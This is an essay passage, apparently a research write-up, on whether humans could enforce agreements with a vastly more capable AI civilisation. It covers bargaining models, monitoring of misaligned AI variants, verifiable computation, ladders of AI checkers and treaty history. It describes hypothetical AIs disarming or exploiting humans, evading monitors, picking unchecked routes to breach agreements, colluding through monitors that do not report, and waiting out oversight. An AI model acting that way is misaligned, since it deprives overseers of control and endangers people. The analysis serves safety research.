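- *Independence* (*θ*) is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. At 1, it needs nothing from humans.
- *Alignment* is the weight the AI gives to human welfare rather than to its own goal.
- The *cost humans can impose* (*γ*) is the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
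- The *cost of conflict for humans* is the fraction of their pre-AI welfare that they would lose if bargaining failed. It sets their disagreement point.

Humans also need a certain share of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. They used to have all the resources, but AI makes resources more productive. If AI makes resources 20 times as productive in human hands, humans need only 5 per cent of them.

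Mohseni proves that an AI with no concern for humans will agree to leave them better off than before only if

share humans need < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*.

The first term on the right is what the AI would lose without human help, and the second is what humans could make it lose by retaliating. If the AI could produce 60 per cent of its output alone, the first term would be 40 per cent. That is far more than 5 per cent, so a good deal is possible even if humans can't threaten the AI at all.

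Once the AI no longer needs humans, the first term is zero and the deal depends entirely on what humans can threaten to destroy. Suppose the AI could produce 100 units with all the resources. If it leaves humans 5 per cent, it produces 95. If bargaining fails and humans destroy 6 units, it produces 94, so it prefers the deal. Suppose the AI then becomes ten times as capable, but humans can still destroy only 6 units. It would get 950 from the deal and 994 from a conflict, so it would prefer conflict. The threat has fallen from 6 per cent of its output to 0.6 per cent. Humans could therefore bargain for at most 0.6 per cent of the resources, which would leave them as well off as before only if AI made resources about 167 times as productive in human hands.

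A large enough threat makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. If humans could destroy 8 per cent of the AI's output, any share between 5 and 8 per cent would suit both sides. But if the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it was more patient or acted faster, and a conflict would leave humans with half their former welfare, the AI would offer them only about 1.9 per cent, just enough to make them prefer the deal to a conflict. Mohseni also notes that an AI restrained only by a threat would do better if humans weren't there. It would therefore have a reason to look for ways to disarm them.

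An AI that cared enough about humans would leave them a good share without any threat. How much it must care depends on its other goal. Mohseni shows that if the AI always has valuable uses for more resources, the weight it must place on human welfare approaches 1 as its capability grows. In the 5 per cent case, an AI with all the bargaining power needs a weight of about 0.93 at a capability of 100 and 0.993 at 1,000, though these figures depend on the units. If the AI's goal can be satisfied, a smaller weight may be enough.

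The model assumes, without proving, that a more capable AI needs humans less and has less to fear from them. The damage humans could do might instead grow with the AI economy if, for example, the whole economy ran through a few cables that humans could cut. Mohseni also accepts that an AI might leave humans alone if it could get everything it wanted without touching their resources. But the model has no variable for how well humans can detect a breach. It assumes that both sides receive the shares they agreed on, and even then humans can end up with very little.

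### Keeping aligned AIs common

Detection matters more in another part of Mohseni's model, where the AI population contains many variants. Aligned variants leave humans a share of the resources they control, while misaligned ones leave nothing. If variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, the misaligned ones have an advantage. If monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and then take away a fraction *σ* of its resources, misaligned variants still spread when *σ* × *q* is less than the share that aligned variants leave to humans.

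This has the same form as the deterrence model, but it works even if the AIs don't respond to threats. Sanctions, such as developers retiring a variant or customers abandoning it, keep misaligned variants rare by slowing their growth. If aligned variants leave humans 5 per cent and monitors take half of a detected variant's resources, a detection rate just above 10 per cent is enough to stop misaligned variants from spreading. If AIs got better at hiding and the rate fell to 8 per cent, the misaligned variants would take over. Better checks could therefore be decisive even if they weren't very good.

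If the monitors are also AIs, the detection rate falls as misalignment spreads, because misaligned monitors don't report what they see. If the rate is 40 per cent when nearly every AI is aligned, it drops to 10 per cent once three quarters are misaligned, and beyond that point sanctions can't reverse the spread. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the AI population. People running a simple proof-checking program that they understand would qualify, though only for breaches the program can detect.

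Somebody also needs the power to take half of a misaligned AI's resources. Humans have that power while they run the data centres, but later they would probably have to rely on aligned AIs. Barak thinks humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence this way, because the harm it can do depends on its relative power. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world two centuries ago, but today it is a poor country among much stronger ones.

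Mohseni is less hopeful because every AI that cares about humans benefits when another AI supports them, so each would rather leave that support to the others. The AIs that do provide it grow more slowly. If any AI with resources cares too little about humans, the human share eventually falls to the pre-AI standard or below it, even if a few other AIs are generous.

### Rival AIs and patient rulers

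Thompson uses the later games to examine what might restrain an AI that humans can't punish at all. In one, several equally strong AIs rule different areas, and people can move some of their zinc production from one area to another. Suppose the local AI gets 100 units of zinc this year if it steals everything, but only 20 a year afterwards because many people leave. If it takes little enough that people stay, which Thompson calls skimming, it gets 60 every year. Skimming is the better plan if the AI values each year's zinc at least half as much as the previous year's.

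In another game, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. The same calculation applies, because people who have lost everything produce less. Like a king with a secure throne, a patient AI would tax its subjects instead of ruining them. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because it could last indefinitely, and warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could therefore backfire. The AI could still exploit people, and Thompson accepts that it might enslave them and keep them healthy because healthy slaves produce more.

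In Thompson's bleakest game, an AI has only one chance to take the zinc, so humans produce just enough for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, so it has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson borrows this idea from research on trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. The strategy works less well if humans compete with one another. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same thing from several similar groups, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

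Checkable evidence would help most when people can move. Those deciding where to live need to know how each AI treats the people it already rules, and an AI with a good record would want to prove it. A proven breach would then deter future residents, so the evidence would add to *S*. Under a single ruler, people have nowhere else to go, and the ruler restrains itself because it would otherwise lose output. But Thompson points out that even this ruler might gain by binding itself to a fixed tax, because people invest more when they expect to keep the proceeds. For this to work, people would need to be able to check that the limit was real.

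All these games assume that the AI wants what humans produce. Mohseni calculates that AIs competing for human partners will offer at most 1 − *θ*, the fraction of output they can't produce alone. If they can produce 98 per cent alone, humans can get at most 2 per cent, less than the 5 per cent they need in the earlier example. Thompson suggests that humans could compensate a self-sufficient AI for reducing harm such as pollution. They would have to offer something it valued, and it is hard to see what that would be if it needed nothing from them.

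### Reputation among AIs

An AI that doesn't need humans may still need other AIs, and they might refuse to deal with a known cheat. A record of broken promises could be valuable information to them, though it would be of little use if they could read each other's code.

Good evidence would remove one common obstacle to joint punishment. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia but failed to convince other governments. Many of America's friends concluded that they couldn't trust the administration's evidence. With a certificate that anyone can check, rival AIs could confirm a breach without trusting the humans who reported it.

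Roberts also suspects that some governments argued about evidence because arguing was easier than imposing sanctions. Others had little at stake. North Korea's breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not threaten countries in the Middle East, and they showed little interest in enforcing the treaty against it. East Asian countries showed similarly little interest in enforcement against Iraq. AIs could behave the same way if a broken promise to humans posed no danger to them, even if the proof was clear.

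Breaking a promise to humans may also be weak evidence of how an AI treats its equals. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in If Anyone Builds It that the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans evidently did not expect this to hurt their dealings with others much. Those powers no longer feared retaliation from their victims, so they behaved as if they were in the last round of a game. Another AI could reasonably conclude that an AI that cheated humans would still keep its word to anyone able to retaliate. Reputation would protect humans better if AIs couldn't tell which parties were weak, or if some AIs expected to become the weaker party themselves. An AI that might fall behind its rivals would have a reason to punish those that betray the weak.

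### Shared law and property

Laws could give AIs a more direct interest in how other AIs treat humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that, under today's law, humans and AIs face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. The two sides could then make many small trades over a long period, and the prospect of future trade would make attacking less attractive. A right not to suffer needless harm would do much less to discourage an attack, because it wouldn't give AIs a way to trade.

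Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni). The economist Robin Hanson tries to cover that case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which compares humans among far more capable AIs to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the inhabitants to respect their property. If AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on what they own. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that enforcing contracts would be easier and safer than trying to prove that AIs and all their successors will keep benign values.

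Hanson's proposal has an advantage over the other sources of *S* because it doesn't require AIs to want anything that humans make. They would punish the theft of a human's land because they needed secure property themselves. Checkable evidence is also most useful here. A court has to establish who owns what and who promised what. Digital signatures and public records can settle many such questions with little effort, and an AI judge could use them to confirm a human's title in an instant.

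The weakness is that AIs could protect one another's property strictly while allowing any AI to take a human's, as long as everyone understood the exception. Mohseni replies to Hanson that somebody has to enforce the law once humans have lost their leverage. If an AI does it, humans depend on how much that AI cares about them. Human owners would be safer if their property were so mixed up with the AIs' that nobody could take one without endangering the other.

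### The treaties with Native Americans

The United States made this kind of exception when it protected its own citizens' property but broke agreements with the peoples whose land they wanted. In *Pen and Ink Witchcraft*, a history of these agreements, Calloway (2013) counts about four hundred treaties between Native peoples and the United States from the American Revolution to 1871. The written terms were a problem for the weaker side even before anyone broke them. The book's title comes from Egushawa, an Ottawa war leader who complained in 1791 that Americans could make their treaties "speak things we never intended".

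Commonplace's *Indian Treaties Redux*, a review of the book, explains that treaty terms changed with the balance of power. In the colonial period, peoples such as the Iroquois were strong enough to insist on their own interests, and treaties mostly dealt with trade, war, peace and crime. As the settlers grew stronger, treaties became a way to take land. The United States later cancelled the concessions it had made when Native peoples were more powerful.

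In the 1830s the Cherokee could point to a clear breach and had a court ruling in their favour. A Georgia law barred non-Cherokees from living on Cherokee land without a state licence. In 1832 the Supreme Court found it void because it conflicted with the Constitution, federal laws and treaties. According to Teaching American History's *Worcester v. Georgia*, both Georgia and President Andrew Jackson ignored the ruling, and the missionary who had brought the case stayed in prison. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Forcible Removal of the Cherokee Nation* dates the start of the Cherokees' removal to May 1838.

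The breach of the Fort Laramie treaty was just as visible. In 1868 the United States set aside the Black Hills of Dakota for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and thousands of people moved in. Congress took the land without the tribes' consent less than nine years after the treaty (Smithsonian Magazine, 2018). It did so by passing an act, so nobody needed an inspector to discover the breach. In the deterrence model, *q* was 1, but the gold was worth more to the United States than any penalty the Sioux could impose.

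These treaties are an imperfect guide to AI. Settlers wanted particular land that other people lived on, whereas an AI civilisation might have better sources of energy and metal elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some European groups mostly kept their agreements, and that some of the tribes involved still exist. According to the review of Calloway's book, his main examples do not represent the experience of all Native peoples. But the history does show that even when a breach is public and a court has confirmed it, the weaker party can be left without a remedy if the stronger party doesn't want to provide one.

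The written promises became useful again when the stronger party changed. In the twentieth century, Native activists and tribal governments used the old treaties in American courts to claim rights that earlier governments had denied them. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the Sioux, and the compensation for the Black Hills came to $102 million. By then a century had passed, and the people who took the land had never had to pay. Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* reports that the Sioux have refused the money, now more than $2 billion, because they want the land back.

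## Whether checking keeps working if the capability gap is permanent

The Sioux could use their treaty again once American courts became more willing to enforce it. A weaker party can hope for a similar change in the stronger one, or hope to catch up. Premise 5 is that verification would still protect humans if neither ever happened.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described technological maturity in 2013, and Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) uses the idea to explain why future societies might be far more stable than past ones. Once nothing important is left to invent, inventions can no longer upset a settled order.

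A capability gap *freezes* if both sides stop improving while the AI civilisation is still ahead. For example, the AI civilisation might do a trillion times as much computing as all the machines humans trust, both now and a million years later. A gap *widens* if the AI keeps pulling further ahead. This could happen even after maturity, because an AI civilisation with nothing left to invent can still build more of the same machines. If it spread through space at a steady speed in every direction, it would occupy 1,000 times the volume after ten times as long. Humans might own mature machines too, but these would narrow the gap only if humans could rule out tampering.

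### What a larger gap costs the verifier

For an exactly stated computation, a huge increase in the prover's work can add very little to the verifier's. In the layered proofs of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, when a calculation grows from 10¹⁵ operations to 10³⁰, the base-2 logarithm in the formula for the verifier's work only doubles, from about 50 to about 100, and its square quadruples. The phone that needed 2.5 billion steps to check how the AI routed power would need 10 billion.

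That comparison keeps everything else the same, but according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), the verifier's work also grows in proportion to the input's length and the number of layers. The smaller calculation had 1,000 layers of 10¹² operations each. If the AI did the larger one by running the same machines for longer, it would have 10¹⁸ layers. The verifier would then need about 10²² steps, which would take a phone doing a billion steps a second more than 300,000 years. An argument based on a hash function can avoid this dependence on layers, but its soundness then depends on the hash function.

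The prover also has to do extra work. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011) names two main obstacles to wider use: somebody has to write the computation as a circuit, and the prover's work grows faster than the circuit does. For the simplest tasks it tested, checking took about as long as solving the problem without a prover. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) adds that these methods suit only certain classes of circuit. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) has since extended them to approximate arithmetic, which most scientific computing uses.

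Checking holds up much worse for terms that need human judgement. In the oversight games described earlier, overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw got stronger. If catching a lie were like beating a stronger player at chess, a 400-point rating gap would leave the judge with about 1 chance in 11, an 800-point gap with 1 in 101, and a 1,200-point gap with 1 in 1,001. Each further 400 points would divide the odds by ten. Real oversight need not follow the chess formula, and an honest debater as strong as the liar could slow the decline. But nobody has found a method of judging that stays reliable however large the gap gets, as sum-check does.

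If the capability gap stopped changing, people might at least stop getting worse at judging the AI's work. But the AI could still spend centuries learning which explanations people accept, while people stayed much the same.

### Which terms stay checkable

Nobody has counted how many terms of a realistic agreement would be exact, and a count would mean little because drafters can split one term into ten. In the running example, three of the five terms are exact: the fixed quantity of power, the proof about the control program and the routing calculation. Checking fair treatment depends on judgement, and checking the weapons ban depends on access to places humans may never see. But these two terms cover more of the ways the AI civilisation could kill people than the three exact ones do.

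The AI can also choose where to act. Suppose there are 100 ways to take land from humans and reliable checks cover 95 of them. An AI that picked one at random would get caught 95 per cent of the time, but one that had read the agreement would pick from the other five and never get caught. An AI could also drift into breaking the agreement without intending to cheat. A school that inspectors judge only on arithmetic may gradually stop teaching history, and an AI that cares about its compliance record could similarly start to neglect the parts of the agreement that nobody checks.

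While invention continues, it adds ways to do harm that no drafter of an agreement has thought of. At technological maturity no new ones appear, but perhaps only the AI knows what they all are. Drafters could respond by listing what the AI may do and forbidding everything else, so that using a new invention would be a breach unless humans had approved it. The AI would give up much more under such an agreement and would want more in return. Humans would still have to notice any unlisted action.

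Humans may themselves let more activity go unchecked. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. Legislatures that see it perform well might give it more tasks by ordinary votes. In an emergency it might exceed its mandate, and people would probably approve afterwards because it had succeeded. Vague boundaries between tasks would give it further reasons to expand its role. Each step could be democratic and sensible, yet together they could leave humans trusting the AI with most of what they had once checked.

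### Which supports last

An agreement that lasts for thousands of years would depend on several kinds of support, and they don't age alike.

| Support | What can end it | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems, such as the one behind sum-check | nothing | not needed |
| Hardness assumptions | someone finds a faster method | a different assumption, or a proof of hardness |
| Hardware | wear or tampering | new machines from a source humans trust |
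| Institutions | forgetting, corruption or lack of money | training and regular practice |
| Specifications | changes in the world or in the meaning of words | new terms that both sides accept |

A hardness assumption is true or false from the start, and only people's knowledge of it changes. When Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found weaknesses in current cryptography, defenders could still respond. Anthropic reports that both companies moved up the switch to new standards based on different mathematics, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Goldwasser advises choosing key sizes large enough to allow for further progress by AI.

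Both remedies depend on defenders knowing fairly well what attackers can do. If human tools stopped improving, humans would stop finding new attacks, whether or not the AI already had them. A thousand years without a known break could then mean only that humans had reached the limit of their ability, even though it would look like strong evidence of security. Humans might also be unable to confirm a warning. Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that an attack which merely speeds up code-breaking is hard to verify.

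An AI could turn a hardness assumption into a theorem by proving that no method breaks a code faster than some limit. A proof kernel could check the proof, and the code would be permanently safe against any attack the theorem covers. Nobody has such a proof for the codes that protect the internet. In the meantime, two inspectors who meet in person could share a long list of coin tosses and use each part once to authenticate a message. That method has already been proven secure, but the inspectors have to meet again when the list runs out.

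Specifications may be the hardest support to preserve. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the Bible, which people can still read, though they can't ask its writers about technologies invented since. A term protecting "farmland" could become useless if food came from factories. The sum-check protocol would also require someone to keep tossing coins, even after everyone who remembered the reason had died.

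### The arithmetic of long periods

Suppose that every year there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal breach, meaning one that nobody detects in time and that humans can't recover from. The chance of surviving *n* years is then 0.999ⁿ.

| Period | Chance of no fatal breach |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 37% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% |

A system of checks that seems excellent over a human lifetime would almost certainly fail over 10,000 years. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk of failure would have to be about 1 in 95,000.

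The risk might not stay constant, however. *AGI and Lock-in* lists new technology as one cause of past instability that would disappear at technological maturity. If nobody could invent new ways to cheat, humans could gradually close the old ones. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and then shrinks by a hundredth of its value every year. The chance of never suffering a fatal breach is then about 90 per cent. But the risk has to keep falling. If it levelled off at one in a million a year, the chance of lasting a million years would be only about one in three.

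The table also treats the yearly risk as known. Humans might think it equally likely that the risk is 0.1 per cent and that it is zero, perhaps because the AI has no wish to cheat. Their chance of surviving 10,000 years would then be about 50 per cent. After 1,000 years without a disaster, they could raise their estimate that the risk is zero to 73 per cent. This reasoning works for accidents, which can happen in any year, but an AI that was waiting for a better moment would also cause no disasters during those 1,000 years.

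A fixed capability gap is much better for humans than a widening one, which keeps giving the AI new ways to get around old checks. If the gap stays fixed, the risk could settle at a low level.

### Ladders of trusted checkers

Humans might bridge a large capability gap with a chain of AI checkers, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, until the last could match the AI civilisation. If the chain has 50 links, each link is 99 per cent reliable, failures are independent and any failure would break the chain, it works with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. For the chain to be 99 per cent reliable, each link would have to be about 99.98 per cent reliable.

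Redundancy can reverse this result. If three independent checkers vote at each link, the link fails only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. The ladder then works 98.5 per cent of the time, or about 99.95 per cent with five checkers at each link. Engineers use the same principle to get reliable results from unreliable parts, and *AGI and Lock-in* points out that the extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

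These figures depend on the checkers failing independently. Suppose half of each checker's failures come from a flaw that all the checkers at that link share, such as a gap in their training. The shared flaw then breaks each link 0.5 per cent of the time, however many checkers vote, so the ladder can't hold more than about 78 per cent of the time. A clever adversary would look for shared flaws, and the false Collatz proof that two kernels both accepted illustrates this on a small scale.

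*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several ways to make the checkers more reliable. Their operators could frequently reset them to a thoroughly tested version, leaving them little time to drift. Copies with different experiences could vote, and several testers with extra computing power could examine each slightly stronger system. Even then, a system might behave badly only when it was given an input the testers could not produce, such as the factors of a 2048-bit number. The proposed safeguard is to supervise a system whenever such an input appears, which works only if the supervisor recognises the input.

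When a claim can be stated exactly and proved, a proof-checking kernel that people can read will check the strongest AI's proof directly, so there is no chain of intermediate AIs to corrupt. Such a chain is useful for questions of judgement, but each link is least reliable there. If the capability gap keeps widening, people also have to keep adding links.

### Agreeing early or waiting

Humans have more leverage now than they would after falling permanently behind, which is a reason to make binding agreements early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) examines such agreements between people and between great powers, and compares them to insurance, which a homeowner can't buy after lightning has struck the house.

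In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining decisive power. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep 1. If each side values every tenfold increase in resources equally, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each is therefore far better for both. As one side becomes more likely to win, the gain from a deal shrinks, and the stronger side would reject an even split once its chance of winning passes about 92 per cent.

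The same assumptions give a rough idea of what humans could get from an AI at different times:

| Humans' chance of winning without a deal | Most that the AI would leave them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,900 units |
| 10% | about 6,000 units |
| 1% | about 880 units |
| 0.1% | about 90 units |

These are upper limits, because the AI might bargain for much more than its minimum, and they assume that the AI dislikes risk. An AI that valued every unit equally would leave humans at most about 100 units when they had a 1 per cent chance of winning. In either case, the opportunity for a deal disappears once the AI is sure of winning.

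The objection to acting early is that people would make permanent decisions before they understood them. Forethought cites 1990s Russia, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with high inflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. Humans might similarly accept a fixed quantity of power that seemed generous in 2030 but turned out to be a tiny part of what they could have had.

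As one safeguard, Forethought considers limiting a deal to the next 20 years or so and leaving later terms for later talks. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. Forethought also considers limiting how much anyone may give away, perhaps to 10 per cent of a future claim, or letting an agreed AI model cancel terms that were unwise from the start.

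These safeguards work better between equals than for a party that is falling behind. Forethought warns that new terms will reflect whatever balance of power exists when the parties renegotiate. If the gap kept widening, every review date would give the AI a chance to take back what it had conceded. The power to cancel is equally dangerous if the AI controls the model that decides whether to cancel. A limit on what humans can give away avoids both problems because it protects them without requiring any later decision.

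Enforcement is the larger difficulty. Forethought suggests that two powers could grow in step, each ready to punish the other's small breaches. This requires that each can see the other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both are patient. A permanent gap undermines the first two conditions. Forethought also proposes AI systems that punish their own side for a breach, and a jointly built force that both sides have checked. Humans would have to inspect such systems while they still could, which is another reason to begin early, although the systems would then be new and untested. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" about enforcement between great powers, but its reasons apply less well to humans and an AI civilisation, because humans may have little to contribute to a joint force after the first few years.

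### Institutions that could hold terms fixed

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could make an early agreement last. People would store the agreement's purpose in AI minds that could interpret it in new situations, with copies in many places and error correction to prevent accidental changes. In hard cases, the institution upholding the agreement could start a fresh copy of the original interpreter, whose values had not had time to drift. One goal the paper mentions is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

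Holden Karnofsky relied on a similar idea in a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history. He later called it one of the weakest points of the series, and in *Weak point in “most important century”* he describes his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* goes into much more detail, but it also expresses less confidence about keeping AI goals stable than about storing information or surviving disasters.

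The proposal also requires the institution to be stronger than everyone it governs, and its AI watchers may not understand the plans of a much more capable system. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that the institution might therefore have to ban all superior AI. It would protect the agreement by preventing a large gap between itself and the AI civilisation, so the proposal does not show that checks can keep working despite such a gap. Humans would have to set up the institution before any AI could refuse to join, and would then depend on it completely. A mistake in its goals could last as long as the institution did.

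### Accountability across an extreme gap

Some people would go further and say that nobody can hold an authority to account if it is vastly more capable than those it governs. Rost develops the argument from three parts of accountability: people can see what an institution does, make it justify itself, and impose sanctions. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one. If three independent safeguards each missed 20 per cent of abuses, fewer than 1 per cent would get past all three. Rost argues that the safeguards fail together when the capability gap is extreme, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate the institution. A second and third safeguard would then add almost nothing.

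More openness might not help. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools may reveal hidden reasoning, but they may not make it possible to follow. A permanent gap could also threaten human freedom. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is unfree under a master who could interfere at will, even if the master is kind and never does. By that standard, an AI civilisation that kept every promise would still dominate humans if they had no effective way to challenge it.

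Rost classes the failure of accountability as dependent on current technology, so he does not conclude that accountability is impossible. But he thinks the tendency of its parts to fail together may go deeper. He considers freedom from domination a harder problem because it needs new theory rather than better institutions. He also addresses the objection that a superhuman government was bound to fail standards made for human ones. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well and secret sentencing software doing badly.

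Exact verification is a partial exception to Rost's argument. Someone who runs a proof kernel doesn't have to follow the AI's reasoning or be able to evaluate the AI, so this safeguard can keep working when the others fail. It can't make up for lost sanctions, and it covers only what people have managed to specify. Rost suggests limiting a superintelligent authority to areas where people can judge the outcome, and having several AIs check one another. People will notice losing their power supply without an AI's help, but they are much less likely to notice a weapon on an asteroid and would have to hope that another AI reported it.
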